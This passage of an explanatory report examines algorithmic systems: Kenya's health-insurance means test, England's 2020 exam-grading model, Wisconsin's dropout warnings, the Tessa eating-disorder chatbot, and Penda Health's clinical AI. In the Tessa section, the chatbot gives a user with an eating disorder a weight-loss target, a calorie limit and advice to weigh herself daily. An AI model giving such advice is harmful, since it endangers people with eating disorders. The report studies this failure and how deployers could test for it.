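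SHA's other evidence is the range of premiums it has set. *SHA defends means-testing tool amid scrutiny over healthcare premiums* (Nyambura, 2026) reports that 45 percent of the informal households SHA assessed owe between 300 and 500 shillings a month, 47 percent owe between 501 and 850, and only 0.4 percent owe more than 3,500. Most premiums are therefore low in absolute terms, but the figures cannot show whether they are correct, because SHA does not know the households' true incomes. The figures also imply that more than half of these households owe more than the old premium of 500 shillings, although membership used to be voluntary and SHA says the benefits are now better.

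Identifying the poor without a formula had not gone well either. In 2020–21 the government began paying NHIF premiums for poor households, and counties relied on village elders and community volunteers to identify them. *Who Is Poor?*, a policy brief from the KEMRI-Wellcome Trust health research programme in Kenya, reports that local politicians influenced the lists, sometimes to reward supporters. The subsidy scheme enrolled 882,291 households, but only 48 percent completed the registration needed to use it, and many did not know they were members.

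The brief also suggests broader rules, such as free cover for everyone in a drought-prone district or for all children under five. These rules would leave out fewer poor people and would not require anyone to estimate a family's income. But they would also cover people who could afford to pay, so the government would have to fund more of the cover from taxes.

### Who pays

Peris Nduta, who washed clothes for a living near a rubbish dump in Nairobi, avoided registering until she fell and broke her leg. The system set her premium at 650 shillings a month, which corresponds to a predicted monthly income of about 23,600, and the hospital told her to pay the whole year's 7,800 at once before her operation. Her friends raised less than half. The hospital sent her home and operated a week later, and she has not been able to afford further premiums or aftercare.

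Requiring annual payment may have done as much harm as the formula. Salaried workers pay monthly through their employers, while self-employed people have to pay a year's premium at once. Even a correct premium at the minimum rate would have been 3,600 shillings.

The Elephant reports that 650 shillings a month is 10 percent or more of income for many people below the poverty line. This is roughly right for someone who lives alone, because the urban line is 7,193 shillings a month. But the premium covers a whole household, while the line is per person. A family of four exactly at the line would have about 28,800 shillings, and 650 is 2.3 percent of that. The burden is therefore heaviest for small households and those far below the line.

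Few informal workers pay at all. According to Ruto, 33.7 million people had registered by November 2026, but Africa Check's *Kenya* (2026) points out that registration does not mean a person has active cover. For the period to March 2026, SHA reported 16.8 million principal members, 12.6 million of them in the informal sector and 4.2 million in the formal sector. Only 4.78 million members were actively contributing. If nearly all the formal members were among them, as payroll deduction would suggest, only around 5 percent of the informal members were paying.

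The formula is probably one reason, since a household that gets a bill it can't afford can do little but ignore it. It cannot be the only reason, because most informal workers also stayed out of the old fund, which charged a flat 500 shillings. Grace, a health volunteer in Nairobi who helps people register, told the reporters that some of her clients were dying at home because they could not pay. Her account is serious evidence that people go without care, but no study has measured how many go without it because of a wrong prediction.

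### The courts

Kenyan judges have criticised the scheme several times without stopping it. In July 2024 the High Court declared the insurance law unconstitutional, mainly because the public had too little say in it (summarised in ICJ Kenya's *Joseph Enock Aura v Cabinet Secretary Ministry of Health and 11 Others*, 2024). The Court of Appeal suspended that ruling on 20 September, and the scheme launched on 1 October.

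Four doctors then challenged the means test itself. They argued that it was discriminatory to charge salaried workers on their gross pay and everyone else on an estimate. Unlike the audit, they were mainly concerned about salaried workers, whose gross pay includes money they need for other obligations. In Kenya Law's *Mweresa & 3 others v Social Health Authority & another* (2025), the judge left the question to two cases already pending.

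In March 2026, Justice Bahati Mwamuye ruled in one of those cases that the government had violated the rights to health and dignity by launching the scheme before its registration and computer systems were ready. Hospitals had denied some patients dialysis and cancer treatment. These harms came from the rushed launch, and Mwamuye did not attribute them to the income formula. The judge upheld the regulations and kept the scheme running, because more than 18.7 million people had already joined.

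But he also gave the government 90 days to produce a plan with "fair and effective means-testing mechanisms" for informal workers, according to Gitonga's *SHIF rollout unconstitutional, court rules* (2026). Capital FM's *Court rebukes govt over hurried SHIF rollout, demands quarterly progress reports* (2026) adds that he required an accessible complaints mechanism and a year of progress reports. An order like this could help overcharged families more than striking down the law would, if the court checks how accurate the new means testing is.

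In November 2026, the High Court declared a 2 percent fee on SHA's payments to hospitals unconstitutional and gave the government 120 days to correct the procedure, as allAfrica's *Kenya* (2026) reports. The ruling did not affect household premiums. The 90 days for the means-testing plan had run out in June, and in late November Africa Check still described a premium of 2.75 percent of the income that SHA estimates from a questionnaire about housing, services and family members.

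## School systems: England's 2020 exam grades and Wisconsin's dropout warnings

Kenya's health ministry estimated incomes because it had no record of them. England's exam regulator, Ofqual, had a similar problem in 2020, when the government cancelled the summer exams to slow the spread of the coronavirus. Pupils still needed grades, because A-levels, which they take at 18, largely decide which university they can attend. Ministers told Ofqual to treat schools consistently and to keep the national results similar to those of earlier years. Ofqual designed a statistical model, and the exam boards ran it. Ofqual and the boards lacked evidence and time more than money, and had less than five months between the cancellation and results day.

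### How the model set a grade

For each subject, teachers estimated the grade each pupil would most likely have achieved in the exam, ranked the pupils within their school, and sent both to the exam boards. Earlier research suggested that teachers rank pupils well but tend to predict grades that are too high. The model therefore relied on the ranks, and in larger classes it did not use the teachers' grades.

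Ofqual's *Awarding GCSE, AS, A level, advanced extension awards and extended project qualifications* (2020), the technical report on the model, works through a school with 35 pupils in one subject. Simplified a little, the steps were:

1. Take the school's results in that subject over the previous three years. In the example, 6.7 percent of past pupils had earned an A*, the top grade.
2. Use national data to estimate how pupils with given exam results at 16 usually do at A-level. A pupil in the top tenth at 16 had a 36.1 percent chance of an A*, and one just above the middle had a 0.5 percent chance.
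3. Apply those chances to the school's past pupils and to its current ones. This gave expected A* shares of 5.2 and 6.5 percent, so the current group looked slightly stronger.
4. Add the difference to the school's past results, after scaling it down if some pupils had no earlier results on record.
5. Hand out the grades in order of rank.
6. Adjust the grade boundaries nationally, so that each subject's overall results matched a national prediction.

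The fourth step is a short formula:

predicted share = c + r(q − p)

Here c is the school's past share of pupils at a grade or better, p and q are the expected shares for past and current pupils, and r is the proportion of pupils with earlier results on record. In the example, r was 0.89 and the predicted A* share was 6.7 + 0.89 × (6.5 − 5.2), or 7.9 percent. That is 2.8 pupils out of 35, which the model rounded to three. The pupils ranked first to third got an A*, and the fourth got an A.

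A pupil's own results at 16 affected how many good grades were available to the class but had no direct effect on who received them.

### An exceptional pupil in a class of 20

In an invented example, a school has entered 20 pupils a year for this subject and has had no A* in three years. One of this year's pupils had results at 16 in the top tenth nationally. Her teachers rank her first and are sure she would have earned an A*. All the other pupils, past and present, were just above the middle at 16, and everyone's results are on record.

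The school's past A* share is zero. The expected share was 0.5 percent for past pupils and is (36.1 + 19 × 0.5) ÷ 20, or about 2.3 percent, for the current class. The predicted share is therefore 0 + (2.3 − 0.5), or 1.8 percent. Under the model's rounding rule, the top pupil in a class of 20 gets an A* only if the predicted share is at least 2.5 percent, equivalent to half a pupil, so she gets an A instead.

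Being an even stronger pupil would not have helped her, because the top tenth was the highest category and one pupil could add at most 36.1 ÷ 20, or 1.8 points, to the class's share. A second pupil as strong as her would have raised the predicted share to about 3.6 percent, and she would have received her A*. The national adjustment in the last step might also have given her the A*, since she was near the top of the A band, but only if it happened to lower the A* boundary far enough.

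The same arithmetic applied at the bottom of a class. In Ofqual's example, the model predicted that 96.9 percent of the 35 pupils would pass, so the pupil ranked last failed. Across the country, 1.8 percent of A-level entries failed under the model, compared with the 0.3 percent that teachers expected, a difference of about 10,800 entries. In 2019, when pupils sat exams, 2.5 percent of entries failed, so the model's total was not harsh. But some pupils received a failing grade without sitting the exam, partly because earlier pupils at their school had failed it.

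### Small classes and private schools

Past results are a poor guide when only a few pupils take a subject. Ofqual therefore made an exception for small classes, which depended on both the current entry and the number of past pupils. It combined the two with the harmonic mean, an average that stays close to the smaller number:

class size measure = 2 ÷ (1/current entry + 1/past entries)

If the measure was below 5, pupils received their teachers' grades. If it was above 15, they received grades from the model alone. Between 5 and 15, the boards blended the two. For example, a class of 8 with 24 past pupils had a measure of 12, so the teachers' grades counted for 30 percent and the model's for 70 percent. The invented class of 20, with 60 past pupils, had a measure of 30, so its grades came from the model alone.

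This was a sensible response to weak statistics, but teachers' grades were generally higher than the model's, so it favoured pupils in small classes. Such classes are more common in private schools and in subjects like Latin, German and music. About 70 percent of the schools offering those three subjects had groups small enough to use the teachers' grades alone, compared with 9 percent for mathematics. The share of A-level grades at A or above changed as follows:

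| Type of school | 2019 (%) | 2020, under the model (%) | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private | 43.9 | 48.6 | +4.7 |
| State comprehensive | 19.8 | 21.8 | +2.0 |
| Academy (state-funded, run independently of local councils) | 23.6 | 25.3 | +1.7 |
| State selective | 36.0 | 37.2 | +1.2 |
| Sixth-form and further education colleges | 20.5 | 20.8 | +0.3 |

Ofqual observed that such changes vary between types of school in any year, but a spread of 4.4 points was unusual. The year before, the changes for these five types were all within 0.8 points of one another. Private schools gained the most in percentage points, but their results and those of comprehensives both rose by about a tenth relative to 2019. The colleges, which often teach large groups, stand out more because their results hardly rose.

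Ofqual knew in advance that the exception would be generous. It considered lowering everyone else's grades to compensate, but decided against it because pupils in large classes would then have done worse in absolute terms. They still did worse relative to pupils in small classes, who were competing for the same university places.

### The case for the model

The model lowered 39.1 percent of the A-level grades teachers submitted, or about 281,000, and raised 2.2 percent. Most of the reductions were by one grade, but about 25,000 were by two or more.

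Some of these reductions were correct. The teachers' grades would have raised the share of results at A or above from 25.2 percent in 2019 to 37.7 percent. That share had changed by only about one percentage point the year before. In the studies Ofqual reviewed, about a third of teachers' predictions were too high, half were right and a sixth were too low. Teachers told Ofqual in interviews that they had generally predicted how a pupil would perform on a good day. If a third of ordinary predictions are too high, many of the pupils whose grades were lowered in 2020 would also have missed their predicted grades in an exam.

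Ofqual's main argument was fairness between schools. Some teachers had graded more generously than others, and nobody had time to train them to a common standard, so accepting their grades would have penalised pupils whose teachers were cautious.

Ofqual also tested the model on 2019 data, comparing its predictions with the actual results. In 51 of 55 A-level subjects, more than 90 percent of predictions were within one grade of the actual result, excluding schools with fewer than 10 entries. Ofqual considered this broadly comparable with the consistency of ordinary exam marking, in which two examiners can give the same script different grades. It found no evidence that the process had introduced bias against any demographic or social group.

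These tests are good evidence that the model reproduced the overall pattern of results, but they probably overstate its accuracy for individuals, because they relied on the rank orders being correct. In earlier research, the correlation between teachers' predictions and actual grades was between 0.76 and 0.85, which is strong but leaves many pupils in the wrong order. One grade is also a large margin for a pupil whose university offer depends on it.

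The errors may have balanced out across all pupils, but for the exceptional pupil in the invented class the direction of the error was predictable, because the model pulled her grade towards her school's past results. Kenya's formula similarly pulls its estimates for poor families towards the average income. Pupils could outperform their teachers' expectations in an exam, and in the earlier studies one prediction in six was too low, yet the model raised only 2.2 percent of grades.

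### Reversal and inflation

Pupils received their A-level results on 13 August 2020. That day BBC Northern Ireland ran the headline "Dreams ruined by an algorithm", which the Office for Statistics Regulation's *The exams algorithm story is about more than just exams* describes as summing up the reaction across the UK. Four days later the government abandoned the model. Each pupil received the higher of the teachers' grade and the calculated grade, according to Ofqual's *Summer 2020 results analysis* (2020).

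The new rule removed the harm to pupils whose grades the model had lowered, but it caused the inflation that Ofqual had tried to prevent. At least 37.7 percent of A-level grades were now A or above, about one and a half times the 2019 share. The exam boards' published results show that the share in England rose further to about 44 percent in 2021, when teachers again set the grades, and returned to near the 2019 level in 2023. The inflation disadvantaged pupils from other years, who had to compete with these grades, and pupils with cautious teachers. These losses are hard to trace to any one person, which is probably one reason they caused less anger.

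In *Ensuring statistical models command public confidence*, the Office for Statistics Regulation, a watchdog for official statistics, reviewed the grading models used in all four UK nations. Whittaker reports in *Watchdog fears public bodies will avoid statistical models following exam grading backlash* that the review found regulators and exam boards had "worked with integrity" but had not fully communicated the models' limitations. Ofqual also turned down help from outside experts who refused to sign a non-disclosure agreement, according to PublicTechnology.

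More expert advice might have improved the treatment of small classes or unusual pupils, but it could not have resolved the main difficulty. Ofqual had to keep national results steady without any evidence of how individual pupils would have performed. Unlike the number of places in Lebanon, which depended on money, the limit on top grades was a policy choice, because grades cost nothing to award. Its purpose was to protect what grades mean to universities and employers. That aim was reasonable, but Ofqual pursued it with a model that gave some pupils grades they could not have changed through any work of their own.

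### Wisconsin's early warnings

In England the prediction became the pupil's grade, but the Wisconsin Department of Public Instruction used predictions only to advise schools, which could ignore them. About 6,000 students a year were dropping out of the state's public schools, mostly in their last two years of school, according to the department's *Dropout Early Warning System (DEWS)*. Signs of trouble usually appeared much earlier, so in 2012 the department launched a system to identify students likely to drop out when they were in middle school.

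DEWS gave each student a score from 0 to 100, meant as the percentage chance of finishing high school on time. It used attendance, suspensions, changes of school, test results, the student's school, and demographic traits including race and family income. The department labelled students "high risk" if their score was below 78.5 even after adding a margin of error, usually about 3 points. About 11 percent of students received this label each year. School counsellors used it to decide which new students to look at first, and the department recommended starting with the high-risk group.

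### Accurate scores, uncertain benefits

*Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (Perdomo, Britton and colleagues, 2023) examined about 215,000 students with scores from eighth grade, at age 13 or 14, and known graduation outcomes. The system ranked them well. Nearly 97 percent of low-risk students graduated on time, compared with 83 percent of those at moderate risk and fewer than 70 percent of those at high risk. In a random pair of one student who graduated on time and one who did not, the on-time graduate would have the better score about 80 percent of the time. The scores underestimated students' chances of graduating on time, but this mattered little for choosing whom to help first.

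It is harder to tell whether the warnings helped anyone, because the students who received them were already more likely to drop out. The researchers therefore used a regression discontinuity design, which compares people just above and below a cut-off. A student with a score of 75.4 and one with 75.6 are almost identical, but only the first gets the high-risk label. If the label leads to useful help, graduation should be higher just below the cut-off.

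Among 1,888 students within about one point of the cutoff, the high-risk label raised the graduation rate by an estimated 4.8 percentage points. The 95 percent confidence interval ran from a loss of 2 points to a gain of 11.6, so the label may have had no effect. The estimated gain from being labeled moderate risk rather than low risk was smaller, at 2.2 points, and its interval also included zero.

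The evidence supports only the conclusion that a decade of warnings produced no gain large enough to detect with this method, which is weaker than a finding that the system failed. A gain of 5 points would be substantial, roughly the difference in graduation rates between a school at the 35th percentile in the state and one at the 85th. The design also provides little evidence about students far below the line, whose problems counsellors might or might not have noticed without the score.

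The most likely explanation is that schools did too little with the scores. About two-thirds of districts logged in at least once a year, so most had access to them. But *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) notes that the department gave no prescriptive guidance on how to act on a score and did not systematically record what schools did in response. The system also supplied no tutors or money, and *On the Actionability of Outcome Prediction* (2023) points out that a prediction cannot improve a student's results without some action such as tutoring or financial support.

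Studies elsewhere fit this explanation. Perdomo and colleagues describe a randomised trial of 73 schools in three Midwestern states, about half of which introduced an early warning system. After a year, chronic absence had fallen slightly, but suspensions and low grades had not. Education Week (2024) reports on a system in a large urban district that correctly identified students with severe attendance problems. Attendance improved only among those from high-income families, perhaps because they were better placed to respond to a warning.

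### Would a list of schools have done as well?

Perdomo and colleagues also asked whether the state needed individual scores. They trained one model on everything known about each student and a second only on facts about schools and districts, such as school size, average test scores and local income. They tested both on about 40,000 other students and looked at the 11 percent with the highest predicted risk under each model. The on-time graduation rate was 61 percent in the group chosen with individual data and 68 percent in the group chosen from school and district data alone.

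The researchers argue that this difference hardly matters. Suppose schools can offer help that raises any struggling student's chance of graduating by 5 percentage points. Each model selects about 4,400 students, so the help would produce about 220 more graduates whichever model schools use.

The argument assumes that help adds the same 5 points for both groups. The individual model's group contains about 1,700 students who would not graduate on time, and the school-based group about 1,400. If help instead gets a fixed share of these students to graduate on time, say one in eight, the individual model yields about 215 extra graduates and the school-based one about 175. Perdomo and colleagues give a reason to expect the opposite. Students in the school-based group had better attendance and test scores, so they may have been closer to graduating and easier to help. Nobody knows which effect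 is larger, because the state did not record what help students received.

School-level information works this well in Wisconsin because the state's districts are sharply divided by income and race. Five of the state's more than 500 high schools produce a tenth of all its dropouts. Money for those schools could pay for smaller classes or better facilities, which can't be targeted at individual students. But this approach would overlook struggling students in successful schools. About 10 percent of students in the test had less than a 90 percent chance of graduating according to the individual model, but were outside the school-based high-risk group. The researchers warn against applying the result to places with a different geography, such as New York City.

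### False alarms by race

In April 2023 the news site The Markup published records of the department's internal 2021 analysis. The rate of false alarms, meaning warnings about students who went on to graduate on time, was 42 percentage points higher for Black students than for White students, and 18 points higher for Hispanic students. The department had neither changed the system nor told schools about the finding.

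Perdomo and colleagues found what seems to be the opposite disparity. Among students whose actual graduation rate was 80 percent, White students had scores of about 35 and non-White students about 60. A school that helped the lowest-scoring students first would therefore have helped White students before non-White students who were equally at risk.

Both findings can be true if the department's false-alarm rate was the share of eventual graduates who had received a warning. Take 1,000 White and 1,000 Black students with graduation rates close to Wisconsin's actual 94 and 75 percent, and an invented number of warnings:

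| | White students | Black students |
|---|---|---|
| Graduate on time | 940 | 750 |
| Receive a high-risk warning | 80 | 500 |
| Receive a warning but graduate | 60 | 325 |
| Share of warnings that are false | 75% | 65% |
| Share of graduates who received a warning | 6% | 43% |

In this example, a warning about a Black student is more likely to be right, but a Black student who will graduate is also about seven times as likely to be warned. Much of this gap comes from the difference in graduation rates, and part of it would remain even if the system ranked both groups equally well.

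The harm depends on how schools respond to the label. If a wrongly flagged student gets tutoring, the school wastes some time and the student may even benefit. But if the label lowers teachers' expectations, it could hurt thousands of students who were doing well, most of them unaware that a score existed. The estimates near the cut-off are somewhat reassuring because they are consistent with at most a small average loss in graduation, and the results for non-White students alone were similar. However, a label could discourage students who still graduate, and graduation rates would not capture that harm.

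The state withdrew the scores on 12 October 2023. In its letter to districts, the Wisconsin Department of Public Instruction called this a pause to explore tools that "meet the current needs of school staff", and did not mention race or accuracy. In August 2026 the department's page for the DEWS dashboards still listed the data as unavailable and the system's future as under evaluation. Districts are to rely on their own records in the meantime. The withdrawal ended the false alarms. If the label did raise graduation by 5 points, the withdrawal also deprived some students near the cutoff of help.

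## A charity replaces its helpline with a chatbot: the Tessa case

The National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA), an American charity, put a chatbot called Tessa on its website. Tessa talked with people directly, whereas Wisconsin's scores reached students only through a counsellor, who could ignore the scores. In May 2023, as the charity was closing its helpline, users found that Tessa was giving weight-loss advice, which can make an eating disorder worse. An earlier version of Tessa had done well in a randomised trial, but its supplier had since changed the software.

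### Why the helpline closed

NEDA had run the helpline for more than 20 years, and nearly 70,000 people used it in 2022. According to WHYY's *National Eating Disorders Association phases out human helpline, pivots to chatbot*, the helpline depended on five or six paid staff, two supervisors and between 90 and 165 volunteers. Contacts more than doubled after the pandemic began, and many came from people who were suicidal or living with abuse. The helpline could not respond immediately to 46 percent of first contacts, and some people waited 6 to 11 days for a reply.

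Staff and managers agreed that the helpline was under strain but wanted different remedies. Abbie Harper, one of the staff, writes in Labor Notes' *A Union Busting Chatbot?* (2023) that the staff asked in 2022 for more colleagues, continuing training and chances of promotion, but not for more money. Dissatisfied with the response, they formed a union. The National Labor Relations Board (NLRB), the federal agency that oversees union elections, recorded a four-to-none vote for the union on 17 March 2023 in its *National Eating Disorders Association* (2023). On 31 March, four days after the staff notified NEDA that the result was official, the charity told them it was closing the helpline and they would lose their jobs.

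Harper calls this retaliation. NEDA denies that the decision was connected to the union. Its chief executive, Liz Thompson, told The Wall Street Journal (*A Chatbot Was Designed to Help Prevent Eating Disorders*, 2023) that it followed a three-year review by the board, which was worried about growing risks and long waits. Managers also told volunteers that legal duties to report self-harm and child abuse had driven up the charity's insurance premiums.

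Both explanations may be partly true. A long review could explain why NEDA closed the helpline, and the union vote could explain why it acted that week. The long waits show that the pressure was real, but they were also a reason to hire more people, as the staff had asked. A ruling might have settled the matter, but the union withdrew its unlawful dismissal charge on 31 May, according to the docket in NLRB's *NEDA* (2023). Harper later mentioned severance payments in Nonprofit Quarterly's *We Organized Our Nonprofit and Lost Our Jobs*, and still describes the closure as union busting.

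The two sides also disagree about whether Tessa was a replacement. On a recorded call on 31 March, the board's chair told staff to expect "a transition to Tessa, the AI-assisted technology". Thompson later said that the charity had made two separate decisions and that its messages had mixed them up. Tessa had been on the website since February 2022, so NEDA did not introduce it to replace the staff. But WIRED's *An Eating Disorder Chatbot Is Suspended for Giving Harmful Advice* (2023) points out that Tessa was the interactive service that would have remained once the staff had gone.

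### What the trial tested

Ellen Fitzsimmons-Craft, a psychologist at Washington University in St. Louis, led the team that built Tessa with NEDA's money. Most people with eating disorders never get treatment, and the team wanted a cheap way to prevent new cases. An existing online course worked better when a human moderator encouraged users, but moderators cost too much to offer widely. Tessa, an automated substitute, took users through an introduction and eight conversations on subjects such as exercise and the ideal of thinness, using replies the researchers had written in advance.

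*Effectiveness of a chatbot for eating disorders prevention* (Fitzsimmons-Craft et al., 2022) describes a trial that randomly assigned 700 women at high risk of an eating disorder to use the chatbot or join a waiting list. After six months, concerns about weight and shape had fallen more in the chatbot group, a small effect of about a fifth of a standard deviation. A broader measure of eating-disorder symptoms also improved more at three months, but the difference was no longer significant at six. The chatbot made no difference to depression, anxiety or belief in the thin ideal.

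The most important result was that, at six months, the odds of remaining free of an eating disorder were 2.13 times as high in the chatbot group as in the waiting-list group (95 percent confidence interval 1.26 to 3.59). Suppose, for illustration, that 80 of every 100 women on the waiting list stayed well. Their odds would be 80 to 20, or 4. Multiplying by 2.13 gives odds of about 8.5 for the chatbot group, which means about 90 of every 100 women would stay well. The confidence interval corresponds to a range of about 83 to 93 women.

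The trial is good evidence for offering Tessa to women at risk who would otherwise get nothing, but not for replacing a helpline with it, because the trial did not compare Tessa with human support. The programme was also not meant for people who were already ill. During its development, the team screened them out and gave them details of other help, including NEDA's helpline.

### Written replies and generated replies

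The scripted Tessa made mistakes too. *The Challenges in Designing a Prevention Chatbot for Eating Disorders* (Chan, Fitzsimmons-Craft and colleagues, 2022) describes a user who had felt best about her body when she was underweight. Tessa replied that it was "awesome" that she could recognise such a moment. The team replaced many cheerful replies with neutral ones and used an algorithm to choose more suitable answers based on a message's tone. *Ethical Challenges in AI Approaches to Eating Disorders* argues that this algorithm meant Tessa was never truly rule-based. The objection to the label is fair, but the algorithm only helped choose between replies that people had written. The researchers could read every line of their course in advance, and Tessa's usual mistake was to give an otherwise harmless reply in the wrong context.

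A generative model composes new sentences, so nobody can read all its possible answers beforehand. X2AI (later renamed Cass), the company that ran Tessa, added such a model in 2022 as part of an "enhanced question and answer feature". The tested version already used some functions from the company's general platform, including one that recognised and responded to questions. The new feature probably replaced or extended that function. If so, Tessa could have kept delivering the researchers' course while answering users' questions with text the researchers had never seen.

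Sharon Maxwell, a consultant who had struggled with an eating disorder since childhood, tried Tessa in late May 2023 after hearing that the helpline was closing. She asked how it supported people with eating disorders. Michigan Public's *An eating disorders chatbot offered dieting advice* (2023) reports that Tessa's suggestions included resources for "healthy eating habits", and that it gave her a weekly weight-loss target and a daily calorie limit when she asked more questions. Tessa also recommended daily weigh-ins. Alexis Conason, a psychologist who specialises in eating disorders, received the same weight-loss target. *NEDA Suspends AI Chatbot for Giving Harmful Eating Disorder Advice* (2023) reports that NEDA at first dismissed the claims and later deleted its statement. NEDA took Tessa down on 30 May, less than a day after Maxwell sent it screenshots.

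Michiel Rauws, the head of Cass, said in The Wall Street Journal's *How a Chatbot Went Rogue* (2023) that the feature drew only on authoritative sources and that its answers carried disclaimers. Reliance on such sources may help explain the failure, because doctors consider a target like the one Tessa gave generally safe for people who need to lose weight for their health. A feature based on reputable health information could therefore give advice that is acceptable for most of the public but dangerous for the people who visit this charity's website.

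### How much harm it did

According to Thompson, Cass found about 25 unhealthy messages among the 25,000 that people exchanged with Tessa over that holiday weekend. That is one in 1,000, but the total includes users' own messages and conversations that never mentioned food, so the share of weight-loss questions that received a harmful answer must have been higher. However, many users that weekend were testing Tessa after reading about it, and the published accounts do not identify anyone who became ill because of its advice.

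Thompson also said that 5,200 people had used Tessa before then without complaining to the charity. This is hard to reconcile with the complaint about Tessa's advice on snacks that NEDA passed to Cass in October 2022. Even if nobody had complained, that would be weak evidence that Tessa was safe. *Safer for Whom?* (Wang, Chu and colleagues, 2026) points out that people with eating disorders may regard their behaviour as progress towards a personal goal. Users who see it that way might welcome diet tips instead of complaining about them.

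The closure of the helpline probably did more harm than Tessa's messages, although nobody has measured either. Tens of thousands of people a year lost access to someone who would answer them, even if slowly. NEDA kept the helpline closed after withdrawing Tessa, and the journalist Meisenzahl reports that NEDA then had no phone or online chat service. It referred people in crisis to other organisations and continued to offer a screening tool and a map of resources.

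### Who knew about the change

Rauws says NEDA's contract covered the upgrade. Thompson says the charity "was never advised of these changes" and would not have approved them. Both statements can be true, because a contract may allow a supplier to update its software without telling the customer each time. NEDA paid nothing for Tessa, so it probably had little bargaining power over such terms.

The researchers almost certainly did not know about the upgrade. In May 2023, months after it happened, Fitzsimmons-Craft, who was no longer involved in Tessa's development, was still telling reporters that the chatbot "can't go off the rails" because it could not generate answers.

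Two earlier incidents make NEDA's position less clear. In October 2022 Monika Ostroff, who runs another eating-disorder charity, complained that Tessa had told her to replace "unhealthy" snacks with healthy ones. Cass removed the text. Rauws says the text was scripted and did not involve generative AI, while Fitzsimmons-Craft says her team did not write it. If both are right, somebody else had added to the script. Rauws also says that in early 2023 NEDA reported an answer from the generative feature that broke its guidelines. Thompson says she does not know which incident he means, and Rauws has declined to give details, citing the user's privacy. Even if his account is correct, the person at NEDA who reported the answer may have thought it was scripted too.

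After the October complaint, NEDA should at least have asked who could change Tessa's replies. Its own experts had disowned a passage, so it had reason to doubt that it was still offering the program they had tested.

### What a small charity could have checked

A trial supports a claim about a particular system, used by a particular group and compared with a particular alternative. Cass changed the system, and NEDA changed the group and the alternative by pointing helpline users towards Tessa. The trial was still sound, but it no longer described what the charity was offering.

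Few small charities employ anyone who can inspect a supplier's software, but NEDA could have found this fault without such an inspection. During Tessa's development, seven reviewers read more than 150,000 messages in six months. Chan and colleagues put the total reading time at no more than 60 hours, plus eight one-hour meetings.

Asking the right questions would have been cheaper still. If a fraction p of answers is harmful, the chance of seeing at least one in n independent answers is:

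1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If one in 1,000 messages is harmful, the rate Cass reported, a reviewer must read about 3,000 messages for a 95 percent chance of finding a harmful one. If a tester asks only about dieting, and one in ten of those answers is harmful (an invented figure), 29 questions are enough for the same chance, and Maxwell found harmful answers in a single conversation.

NEDA's staff knew better than almost anyone what a harmful answer would look like, but they seem to have had no reason to keep testing the chatbot, because the charity believed its replies were fixed. A contract requiring notice of every change would have given them a reason, as would a short list of test questions to repeat each month. A deployer with more staff can test a language model extensively on its own cases, as Penda Health did in Kenya.

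### Would current models make the same error?

Today's leading models would probably handle Maxwell's first question better, because she mentioned eating disorders. They are less reliable when a user asks for diet advice without mentioning their eating disorder.

In May 2026 mpathic, a company that tests AI systems for mental-health risks, published results for six leading models in long conversations with clinicians. The models generally handled explicit suicide risk well, according to Axios' *AI chatbots struggle with subtle mental health cues* (2026). All of them did worse on eating disorders, where they missed risks that users presented as discipline or fitness. mpathic's announcement, *New AI Benchmarking Reveals Leading AI Chatbots* (2026), discloses that the company works for several AI developers. That could make it lenient towards its clients, but it also has a reason to find problems,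 because it sells help with them. Newer models have since replaced the ones named in the announcement, which include Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2.

In November 2026, Wang and colleagues, including Fitzsimmons-Craft, put 97 real questions from an eating-disorder forum to three newer open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Another AI model graded the replies on seven kinds of harm. The models did well at not helping users hide their symptoms. They did worst at giving safe general health advice and at not encouraging disordered behaviour, which is roughly where Tessa failed. They refused to answer only 0.04 percent of the time.

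When a user's short biography mentioned an eating disorder, the models' safety scores rose by 10 to 14 points out of 100. But the models were much less careful with heavier users, who can also have eating disorders. Answers to people who gave a low body mass index scored 15 to 25 points higher than answers to the same questions from people who gave a high one. The scores may overstate the models' safety, since the grader rated risk lower than a clinician did in 18 percent of the judgements compared and higher in only 7 percent.

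Older, smaller models do badly even on harmless questions. In *Food Noise & False Safety* (Pucci, Hemendinger and colleagues, 2026), a clinician rated 268 exchanges with three such models and judged only 44.7 percent of the replies safe. When users made ordinary requests and mentioned no disorder, she rated about 30 percent of the advice from two of the models as unsafe. These results are weak evidence about the best current systems, but a charity with no budget might well choose a small free model.

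A charity could reduce the risk by instructing its chatbot to assume that any user may have an eating disorder. The gains from disclosure suggest that this would help, although Wang and colleagues put the information in the user's message and did not test instructions from a deployer. The instruction would not stop developers from making unannounced updates to the models they host, which can change how a model handles a given question. Pucci and colleagues avoided hosted models partly because they wanted results that others could reproduce. A charity that builds on a hosted model has to repeat its tests for as long as it offers the service.

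Some developers still use only replies written in advance. Sharp, Marini and colleagues (2026), in *Body Image and Eating Disorder Education Chatbot, JEM, in Australia and Canada*, surveyed users of a rule-based chatbot during its first six months of public use. A rule-based chatbot recognizes less of what people type than a generative one does, but its owners can read every reply it might give, as long as nobody changes it without telling them.

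## Clinics that use a language model: Penda Health in Kenya

Penda Health, a chain of low-cost clinics in and around Nairobi, uses a language model to check its clinicians' work. The model reads the clinician's notes during a visit and warns of possible mistakes. Unlike Tessa, it never talks to patients. The best evidence on its effects is a randomised trial of 9,691 patients, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki et al., 2026). Treatment failed for about 2 percent of patients whether or not their clinician had the tool, and reviewers attributed no serious harm to the tool. An earlier study by Penda and OpenAI, *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness et al., 2025), covered about 40,000 visits and found that clinicians with the tool made fewer errors. The case tests the view that caution is always safer, because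 Penda's patients faced frequent errors before the clinics used AI.

### Many patients and few doctors

Sub-Saharan Africa has about 0.3 doctors per 1,000 people, less than a tenth of the average for the mostly rich countries of the OECD. In Kenya, clinical officers therefore provide much of the primary care. They study for three years, then spend a year as supervised interns. They treat everything from infants' fevers to chest pain in adults. Penda employs more than 100 of them in 16 clinics, which handle about 400,000 visits a year.

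*Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports an audit of Penda's work in 2024, in which physicians reviewed the records of 1,469 visits. The physicians had a safety concern about 37 percent of the clinicians' initial notes, most often an unsuitable medicine. In 9 percent of visits, they thought the possible harm was severe or life-threatening.

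Penda had already tried software without AI, adding decision trees to its electronic records in 2019–20. Together with other quality measures, these raised compliance with certain national guidelines from 40 percent to over 90 percent within a year. But the decision trees covered only some common conditions, and clinicians' history-taking and diagnosis still had large gaps.

### How AI Consult works

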